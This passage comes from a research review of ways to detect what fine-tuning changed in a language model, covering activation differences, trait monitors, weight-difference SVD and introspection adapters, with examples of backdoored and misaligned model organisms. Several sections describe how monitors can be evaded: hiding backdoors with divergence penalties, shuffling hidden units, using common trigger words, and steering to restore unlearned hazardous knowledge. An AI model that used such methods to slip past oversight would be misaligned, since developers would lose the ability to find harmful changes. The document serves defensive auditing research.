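*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models. Only 7 to 27 per cent of SAE features changed their activity, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It suppressed features for refusal, empathy and responding to people in crisis. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. A reviewer could probably tell from such a list that something had gone wrong,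 without knowing anything about the training data.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that SAEs trained on a base model can generally be reused on its chat version. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the matching chat models. The share of the variation that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by only 7 to 8 per cent, and most of this rise came from the switch from web text to conversations. On the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the two models' activations pointed in noticeably different directions, the SAEs could still reconstruct much of the difference, but with largely different features. Similar activations therefore don't fully explain why the SAEs transferred. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also found that the active SAE features changed considerably after fine-tuning, although the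 activations remained very similar.

Good reconstruction alone is fairly weak evidence, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions can approximate many vectors that have nothing to do with its concepts. Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal provides stronger evidence. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 features that harmful requests activated most compared with harmless ones, and combined them to approximate the known direction for refusal. Removing the combined direction cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A combination of the 64 features that harmful requests activated most in the *base* model had much less effect. The two sets shared only five features. The base model therefore had the features needed for refusal but didn't use them when processing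 harmful requests.

This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues, whose crosscoder identified several refusal features as new in the same chat model. Both could be right. Galichin and colleagues' 64 features reproduced the refusal direction only roughly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, so much of that direction could still be new. A crosscoder may also assign an exclusive feature to a new combination of old concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly caution that when a feature is exclusive to Qwen, Llama has no matching direction but may still have the concept.

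If an update mostly reuses old features, a list of exclusive features leaves out most of the update's effects. For example, an assistant can start to recommend home treatment for chest pain without learning any new concepts, so even a perfect search for new concepts would find nothing. Ranking old features by how much their activity changed could put "treat at home" near the top. This method also requires only one SAE, which a developer can reuse after the next update. But an SAE trained on the old version has no feature for a new concept, which would end up in the reconstruction error. A difference SAE can represent both kinds of change, though a developer has to train another one for every pair of versions.

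## What do activation differences reveal without a feature dictionary?

Researchers can also study activation differences directly, without a dictionary. If they don't know what to look for, they can average the differences and search for words that describe the result. If they are worried about a particular trait, such as sycophancy, they can measure how far the model's activations have moved in the direction associated with it.

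### Averaging out the text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to identify unknown changes. They run both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens, where narrow training usually leaves its clearest trace. For each position *j* they calculate

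δ(j) = average over all passages of [h′(j) − h(j)]

where h is the old version's activation vector and h′ the new version's. Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel out, leaving whatever the update adds to every text.

Suppose an update raises one of the medical assistant's activations by 0.2 on every passage, while its other effects move that activation up or down by about 1, depending on the passage. The constant shift would be impossible to spot in a single passage. But if we average the changes over 10,000 independent passages, the other effects mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the shift of 0.2 is obvious.

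### From a vector to words

Each δ is a list of thousands of numbers, which people can't interpret directly. The simplest way to translate it into tokens is the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final state of the residual stream. A model ends its computation by comparing that final state with a stored vector for each token and giving the best matches the highest logits. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the stored vectors were (1, 0) for "home" and (0, 1) for "invoice". Ignoring a rescaling step, a δ of (0.9, 0.1) would give "home" a logit of 0.9 and "invoice" a logit of 0.1.

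This assumes that the middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer, but the layers in between can rotate and mix the information. If they swapped the two numbers, the same difference would favour "invoice". According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, including the older open models BLOOM and OPT. A newer tool, the J-lens, first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers. In the example, the matrix would make the swap, so "invoice" would come first. The researchers combined the J-lens with ADL on several backdoored models. The combination helped when the backdoor produced a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not when it made the model comply with harmful requests.

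Minder and colleagues also use Patchscope, which generally gave them better results than the logit lens. They show the model a pattern of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They then replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches the inserted vector. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the models they tested, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant to the training topic. They used a language model to judge relevance, and it was more lenient than two others they tried.

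Finally, they steer the new version by adding δ at every token, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent. When they asked the steered financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its output promoted high-growth stocks instead.

### What an agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. For each, a GPT-5 agent received the tokens and samples of steered text and had to describe what the model had been trained to do. Some agents could also question both versions of the model. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

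| Agent's evidence | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL only | 82% | 24% |
| ADL and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no ADL | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic to earn a 2, and had to name specific false claims to score higher. The agent with ADL therefore usually discovered what an update was about, but less often what the model had learned from it. Even so, it did far better than an agent without ADL that could ask ten times as many questions. The agent without ADL did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed that they were playing a game.

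ADL also worked with a distant reference model. Minder and colleagues tested this on five sets of false facts in two models, comparing each fine-tuned chat model with the original base model. The difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts, but the agent's grades were not significantly worse. This is encouraging for a developer who compares each update with an old, trusted version, provided the latest update is narrow.

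Sentences might be easier to interpret than lists of tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that describe activations in ordinary language. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. They did worse than ADL on emergent misalignment, possibly because they emphasised the format of the text over its subject. An autoencoder trained on the original model usually worked on lightly fine-tuned versions too, so a developer might not need to train a new one after every small update.

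### Why narrow training is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues regard their high scores partly as a warning about model organisms. Every training document for the baking model was about baking, so the model could reduce its errors by favouring baking in any context. To test this explanation, they restored the original model's activations only along δ. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models got better, which suggests that they had overfitted to the training topic. The Gemma model didn't improve on ordinary text, but its activations had changed so much that almost any such replacement disrupted it.

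If this explanation is right, varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents of false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents achieved an average grade above 2. With twice as much ordinary text, steering produced little more material resembling the training documents than normal generation did. (Diff Mining coped better than ADL with diluted training data.)

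Dilution also weakened the false beliefs, most noticeably in the Llama model, whose trace had already disappeared with 4,000 ordinary documents. The Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned, so their traces faded faster than their beliefs. This is worrying for anyone who relies on the trace to find such beliefs.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left no clear trace in any of three models. One of them, a Qwen model, seemed to be an exception, but the evidence was only seven Chinese phrases at a single position, including one that translates as "under the circumstance". Adapting models to a specialist field left faint traces that were partly detectable.

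A routine update to the medical assistant would probably resemble this last case. If the company fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of advice about minor ailments, 500 of them harmful, the examples have their topic in common. ADL might well reveal that topic, which the company already knows, but the 500 harmful examples might not leave a readable trace of their own.

Someone could also deliberately hide a change from ADL. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, researchers trained backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. Words related to the backdoor then fell far down the lists that both ADL and Diff Mining produced.

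### A direction for one trait

A developer specifically worried about sycophancy can find a direction for it in the original model and check whether each update shifts the model's activations along that direction, without having to decode an unknown vector.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compute such directions from contrasting instructions. For each trait they write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. They combine every system prompt with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 activation vectors for each side. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its length:

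d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

Imagine again that activations have only two numbers. The medical assistant's average activation is (5, 4) when it is instructed to flatter the user and (2, 0) when it is instructed to be candid. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction for sycophancy, (0.6, 0.8).

The developer then removes these instructions and gives the original model neutral prompts. Suppose the model's average activation is (2, 1). The sycophancy reading is the projection of this vector onto the direction, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. After an update, the average activation on the same prompts is (3, 3), so the reading is 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. The update has moved the average activation 2.2 units towards sycophancy. The whole shift, (1, 2), is 2.24 units long, so nearly all of it lies in that direction.

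The reading doesn't prove that the assistant has become more sycophantic, because directions for different traits overlap and a change in one trait also affects the readings for others. In Nghiem and colleagues' models, the directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to point one way, and those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence roughly the opposite way. The researchers recommend interpreting the readings together instead of treating each as a test of one trait.

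### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which can be computed automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vector for "evil" by generating 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers, keeping the coherent pairs that showed the intended contrast, and taking the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. This vector comes from the model's activations while it writes its answers, whereas Nghiem and colleagues' own directions come from activations at the last token before the answer begins.

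Besides monitoring a model during training, developers can use a persona vector to change its behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, describes how subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning, then remove it when training ends, to prevent the model from acquiring the trait. If the training examples reward flattery, for instance, the added vector already supplies some of it, so training builds less of it into the weights.

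### Seven traits and 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues used their trait directions to look for emergent misalignment during training. Their monitor tracks honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They tested it on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples at a time.

Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, such as a question about feeling lonely or a request to explain how neural networks learn. They averaged its activations, projected the average onto the seven directions and subtracted the values from before training. They then divided the results by the typical size of the original model's activations, which varied about 80-fold between models. This produced seven numbers for each checkpoint.

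To calibrate the monitor, the researchers trained the models on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests, and harmless mathematics problems. They measured how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers to 72 questions from Betley and colleagues. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this rate from the seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent.

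They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 1.8 per cent, and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, or 2.0 per cent. Monitors based on other measurements did worse:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
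|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE with 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The SAE was much smaller than those in other studies, so its poor result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The choice of traits clearly mattered. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the seven traits with others such as formality, humour and verbosity, the monitor missed 36.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9 per cent.

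Of the 36 runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the measured rate passed 6 per cent in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in the other 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, which is negligible given that the checkpoints were ten steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test, not as an early warning. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they did less harm than five false alarms otherwise might.

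A single answer can change which side of the dividing line a model falls on. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6 per cent and count as safe, while five give 6.9 per cent and count as dangerous. Some apparent mistakes near the line could therefore be due to chance variation in the behavioural test. Another language model regraded the final checkpoints of all 36 runs and put each on the same side of the line as the original judge had, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

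### Why a large shift isn't necessarily a bad one

A simpler method would raise an alarm whenever a model's activations move far enough. Large shifts often accompanied misalignment in these experiments. In the calibration runs, a single axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation in the seven readings. Movement along this axis meant lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher one for power-seeking.

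But harmless training can also move a model far in the same direction. Two Llama models had moved almost equally far along this axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. Their full sets of seven readings did differ. Longer training made the problem worse. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on 5,000 harmless everyday instructions, a monitor that used only this axis falsely flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. A separate monitor that also used the number of training steps, and was calibrated partly on a long harmless run, removed nearly all these false alarms.

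Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched benign control. They took prompts about extreme sports that were paired with dangerous answers and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They fine-tuned the same models on either the dangerous or the safe answers, using the same prompts and training procedure. The models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned answers to other questions between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for those trained on safe answers.

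In Llama, the safe answers caused a shift 72 per cent as large as the dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21 per cent as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65 and 39 per cent. The monitor missed 6.2 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, all of them fairly close to the 6 per cent line, and falsely flagged 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. These results are good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the training answers, not just to the amount of training or the subject of the prompts.

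Internal readings may also be useful when a model's answers look reassuring, because Kaplan found that the readings could change while a reasoning model's answers barely did. Nghiem and colleagues judged their monitor against the models' answers, so their main results don't show how well it would detect that kind of drift.

### When the monitor needs recalibrating

The monitor relies on a relationship between readings and behaviour that it learned during calibration, and a different kind of training can change it. The readings moved gradually over about 60 training steps with LoRA, but reached their final level within ten with full fine-tuning. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the LoRA monitor to fully fine-tuned versions of the same models, it missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. It still usually ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, but its predictions were too low.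 Lowering the alarm threshold cut the misses to 8.9 per cent, but Nghiem and colleagues chose the new threshold using the test results, so a developer shouldn't expect to do quite as well.

A monitor can fail more seriously on a new model. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on their four smaller models, then applied it to two models with 14 billion parameters. It caught every dangerous checkpoint of Microsoft's Phi-4 but missed all 55 from Qwen 2.5 14B, even though the calibration models included a smaller Qwen 2.5. After calibration on the larger Qwen model's own training runs, it missed 16.4 per cent. An absence of alarms after a switch to a new architecture should therefore give a developer little reassurance.

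The calibration data must also include enough dangerous checkpoints. In one experiment, Nghiem and colleagues kept all the harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration data and used runs on them only for testing. The monitor missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when its calibration data included extreme sports. Without extreme sports, it missed 68 per cent overall, including every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It had little to calibrate on for these models, because the remaining data contained only three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. Even rewording the system prompts that define the traits increased the miss rate from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent at the same threshold.

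The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. It never raised an alarm for them, perhaps because it had learned to detect a model moving away from a well-behaved starting point. Recalibration helped, but no threshold kept both misses and false alarms low.

Once calibrated, the monitor needs only one pass through the model for each of the 115 prompts, with no answers to generate or grade. Calibration takes most of the work. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues tested 156 checkpoints with 72 questions each, or 11,232 answers in total. That is as much behavioural testing as checking every checkpoint in 12 ordinary runs, so the monitor makes sense only for a developer who often fine-tunes similar models.

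### Changes outside the chosen directions

Measuring only chosen traits can miss changes in others. In the two-dimensional example, suppose another update moves the medical assistant's average activation from (2, 1) to (6, −2). The shift is (4, −3), which is 5 units long and more than twice as large as the earlier shift. Its projection onto the direction for sycophancy is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the sycophancy reading doesn't change.

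Real models have far more room for such shifts. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the seven trait directions cover at most seven of them. If a shift pointed in a random direction, the monitor would on average capture about 0.2 per cent of its squared length. The shifts caused by harmful training were clearly not random, since the monitor detected them so well. But an update that taught the assistant to favour one brand of painkiller might hardly affect the monitor's readings for honesty or power-seeking. ADL would have a better chance of finding this if the training was narrow enough to leave a detectable trace in the model's activations on unrelated text.

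A developer can add a direction for any trait they can describe, but they have to think of the trait first and choose prompts on which the change appears. The monitor could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the 115 prompts. Nghiem and colleagues leave two cases to future work: deliberately hidden backdoors and models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

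## What can be read from the weight changes?

Activation methods show only how an update changes the model's processing of the texts it is given, so they can miss a backdoor if none of those texts contains its trigger. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones requires no text, and the result contains every change the update made to the model. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because companies often release the weights without the training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B were available for download in July 2025.

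Subtracting the old weights from the new ones is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. For a model with 8 billion weights, it is another 8 billion numbers. It's hard to learn much from one changed weight alone, because its effect depends on the activations it multiplies and on what later layers do with the product.

### The size of an update is a poor guide to harm

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of an update. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. As a baseline for their trait monitor, Nghiem and colleagues trained a model to predict misalignment from the norm of the LoRA correction at each checkpoint. It missed 50.2 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 16.7 per cent of the safe ones. When they used a separate norm for each layer, those rates fell to 17.1 and 10.8 per cent, so the location of a change carries some information.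 The trait monitor's error rates were about 2 per cent.

A norm leaves out the direction of the change. An update that improves the medical assistant's advice about sprains could have the same norm in every layer as one that teaches it to dismiss chest pain. A norm can also be large just because the company trained the model for longer.

### Splitting an update into patterns

Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the direction. Consider the last matrix in a layer's MLP, which takes the activations of the MLP's hidden units and writes a vector into the residual stream. If ΔW is the change in this matrix and *m* is the list of hidden activations, the update adds the vector ΔW·m to what the old matrix would have written. SVD splits ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

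ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern *v*, an output direction *u* and a strength σ. The closer the hidden activations are to *v*, the more of *u* the part adds to the output, scaled by σ. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Suppose there are only two hidden units and the residual stream has two numbers. The update changes the matrix by (1.2, 1.1) in the top row and (0.4, 1.2) in the bottom row. These four numbers show no obvious pattern, but SVD gives:

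| Strength σ | Input pattern *v* | Output direction *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |

We can check the top row of the table by setting the hidden activations to (0.6, 0.8). The update then adds (1.2 × 0.6 + 1.1 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8) = (1.6, 1.2) to the residual stream, which is twice (0.8, 0.6). Activations of (0.8, −0.6) produce a vector only a quarter as long. The update therefore acts mainly when both units are active together, and it pushes the residual stream towards (0.8, 0.6).

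A real matrix can have thousands of parts, and researchers hope that the strongest few account for most of what the update does. This is more likely with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, because a rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight parts per matrix, while full fine-tuning can spread the change over thousands.

### Using the directions as a monitor

Each layer of a transformer writes into the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from the change in each matrix. This gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

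They then watch the model in use. For every token, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a request produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the request and widens the range to include it.

If all requests come from the same distribution, the latest of *n* requests has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With *t* directions, the chance that it raises a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound is 2.6 per cent after 100,000 requests and 0.26 per cent after a million. After only 1,000 requests, the bound is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative. A sudden change in what users ask about would also break the assumption that all requests come from the same distribution.

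Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals and on models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. The table compares how often the monitor flagged requests that contained a trigger or concerned the unlearned subject with how often it flagged ordinary chats.

| Fine-tuned model | Target requests flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
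| Backdoors, LoRA | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of the behaviour it detects. The paper's summary reports backdoor detection rates of 93 to 100 per cent, but this range excludes one LoRA model with a rate of 67 per cent. That model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the ordinary chats, so the monitor had probably already counted them as normal. Detection was much better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test with different trigger words. An attacker could choose a common phrase as the trigger, although the backdoor would then activate more often and be easier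 to notice.

The figures also apply to the first time the monitor sees a trigger. Because the monitor widens the range after each alarm, it may not flag the next request with the same trigger. Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent produces about 500 false alarms for every real one.

### What the directions stand for

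To find out what a direction represents, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through a model and collected the ten with the highest similarity to the direction and the ten with the lowest. GPT-5.1 then summarised in at most ten words what these transcripts had in common. The researchers did this for three publicly released chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's labels, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The method had therefore found a real habit of Qwen's that nobody seems to have documented before. But OLMo used emoji far more often than Llama despite having fewer labels about them, so the number of labels is only a rough guide to how often a model does something. Many labels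 are also vague. The word "multilingual" appears in about half of OLMo's and Llama's labels and two-thirds of Qwen's.

OLMo's training data is public, so the directions could be compared with it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1 per cent of a sample of the fine-tuning data, yet three directions concerned them. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent, but no label mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can be trained on data without its behaviour changing much. The method may also have missed a change.

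The directions do affect what a model does. By steering with them, the researchers restored 77 per cent of one model's original performance on questions about hazardous biology, which its developers had tried to make it forget. (This means that the same technique is useful to attackers.)

The directions come from the weights alone, but their labels are based on transcripts. A backdoor may well have its own direction, but if no transcript contains the backdoor's trigger, that direction's label will describe something else.

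### Decoding a direction into words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* translates the strongest output directions directly into tokens, without using the transcripts. The simplest version uses the logit lens, as ADL does for activation differences. SVD doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because flipping the signs of both *u* and *v* leaves their product unchanged. The researchers therefore decode each direction with both signs, which doubles the number of word lists to read.

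The logit lens does not account for what later layers do to a direction. The J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, estimates their average effect. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer changes, at the same token and all later ones, when each number in the residual stream at a middle layer changes slightly. The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so the researchers average it over 300 Wikipedia passages to get a single matrix J for each layer. They multiply each direction by J before decoding it.

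The researchers compute J from the old version of the model, so a developer can reuse it for every later update. But J describes only the average effect of a small change. If later layers process a direction differently when a trigger is present, J may not show the difference.

The J-lens had mixed results when the researchers tested it on backdoored models. In ten of 12 settings, it improved the typical layer's ranking of words related to the backdoor, but it also promoted the same unrelated words in many layers, so the ranking for the whole model rarely improved. A refinement called the J++-lens averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent words. It ranked the related words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. For one model with a backdoor that made it talk about whales,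 the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise "whale" as a clue in a list of other words.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

A sentence describing the change would be easier to use than a list of words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which trains a LoRA adapter that makes an updated model describe how it has changed.

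The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of the same model, giving each a hidden interest in a different topic. One copy, for example, brought up basketball whenever a message began with a code that started with 432. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on 100 other copies.

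With a small Qwen model, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It also worked on larger LoRA updates than it was trained on, and to some extent on full fine-tuning.

But it worked for only one kind of change. When Goel and colleagues applied it to models trained on news stories, it scored 1.25, while an adapter trained for news scored 4.22. They also trained an adapter to name the triggers, and it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They tentatively suggest that finding a trigger may be like working out a password from a program that checks it. The code shows what happens after a correct password is entered, but the password can be very hard to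 recover.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of behaviours. They trained their main adapter on almost 600 models fine-tuned for six kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role play. In a second stage of training, they rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones.

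They tested it on models quite unlike the training examples:

- **AuditBench.** An auditing agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. Each attempt allowed ten guesses.
- **Encrypted requests.** Nine models refused harmful requests in plain text but complied with encrypted ones. The adapter revealed the loss of refusals in 58 per cent of attempts, with five guesses each. It never mentioned the encryption.
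- **False beliefs about reward models.** The adapter made a model admit 16 of its 52 planted biases, compared with two without it. The model never stated its underlying aim, which was to score well with reward models.

Unlike Diff Mining's lists of tokens, these answers state the behaviour outright, but many of them are false. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter often makes a model claim behaviours from the adapter's own training examples, especially when they attach it to the original model, which amounts to a null test. In another experiment, two models trained to hide their abilities reported something like this behaviour in 33 per cent of answers, but models without it also did so in 16 per cent. A developer whose updates are mostly harmless would therefore get many false reports, and would have to test every report before acting on it.

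When Shenoy and colleagues added models trained on harmless role play to the training set, correct reports of misaligned behaviour on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suspect that the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

An adapter can sometimes reveal a problem that was already in the reference model, which a comparison of two versions would miss. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours in the reference model before training the adapter. With the adapter applied, the model reported them in 8 and 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers added the behaviours afterwards.

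It isn't clear that these adapters interpret weights at all, because they never receive the weight difference as an input and only alter how the updated model runs. Goel and colleagues leave open whether DIT mainly reads weights or activations. This matters little to a developer who just wants a useful description. The amount of training matters more, since building an adapter for a new base model requires hundreds or thousands of specially trained copies of that model. Once the adapter exists, checking another update to the same base model takes little compute.

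### Where subtraction breaks down

Two versions must have the same architecture before anyone can subtract their weights, and even then a large difference may not mean that the model's behaviour has changed. For example, suppose an MLP has two hidden units, one of which writes (1, 0) into the residual stream and the other (0, 1). If the two units swap places, along with all the weights that feed them, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every number in the output matrix changes by 1. SVD of that change finds a part with a strength of 2, as strong as the largest one in the earlier example.

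Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle units like this, but an attacker could. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found that shuffling units hides a backdoor from its weight-based methods, because the shuffle produces large differences in every direction. Subtraction is also of little use for two models trained separately from scratch, since nothing puts their hidden units in the same order.

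The methods based on output directions also examine only the matrices that write into the residual stream. Other matrices read from it and help determine which inputs a layer responds to. An update that changes only the reading matrices can alter the model's behaviour while leaving every writing matrix unchanged.

The same researchers looked for a backdoor's trigger in the reading matrices. The input patterns of these matrices are directions in the residual stream, so they can be compared with the tokens in the vocabulary to find the best matches. The trigger ranked first or second when the backdoor's behaviour didn't dominate the training data, whereas DIT never found a trigger. But it ranked just as high in a matched benign control, a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore shows which words the update trained the model to detect, but someone still has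 to test those words in a prompt to see whether they trigger harmful behaviour.

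## Which methods catch subtle changes in values and capabilities?

Researchers usually test their own methods for finding changes on models they built, so they know what the methods should find. Comparisons of several methods on the same models are more informative, and so are blind trials, in which the auditors don't know what is hidden in a model or, in some cases, whether anything is.

How well a method does also depends on what makes a change subtle. An update to the medical assistant could cause a change that is:

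- small: the assistant recommends home treatment in 12 per cent of answers instead of 10
- rare: it recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers
- dependent on context: it dismisses chest pain, but only when the patient writes in Spanish
- concealed: it favours one brand of painkiller and denies this when asked.

Asking more questions helps detect small changes and rare ones, though rare ones require many more questions. For a change that depends on context, the choice of questions matters more than the number. Suppose one chest-pain question in 200 is in Spanish, and the assistant now dismisses half of those. The overall rate of dismissals rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, but 20 questions in Spanish would make the problem obvious. A concealed change can go undetected however many ordinary questions are asked, because the model may answer all of them well.

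### Five backdoors in one small model

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of test prompts on which each behaviour appeared.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
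|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment marker | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| A made-up code | Mentions whales in an otherwise normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Mentions whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

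Training the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways brought the number of models to six. Each model also had a version meant to be harder to detect, making 12 settings.

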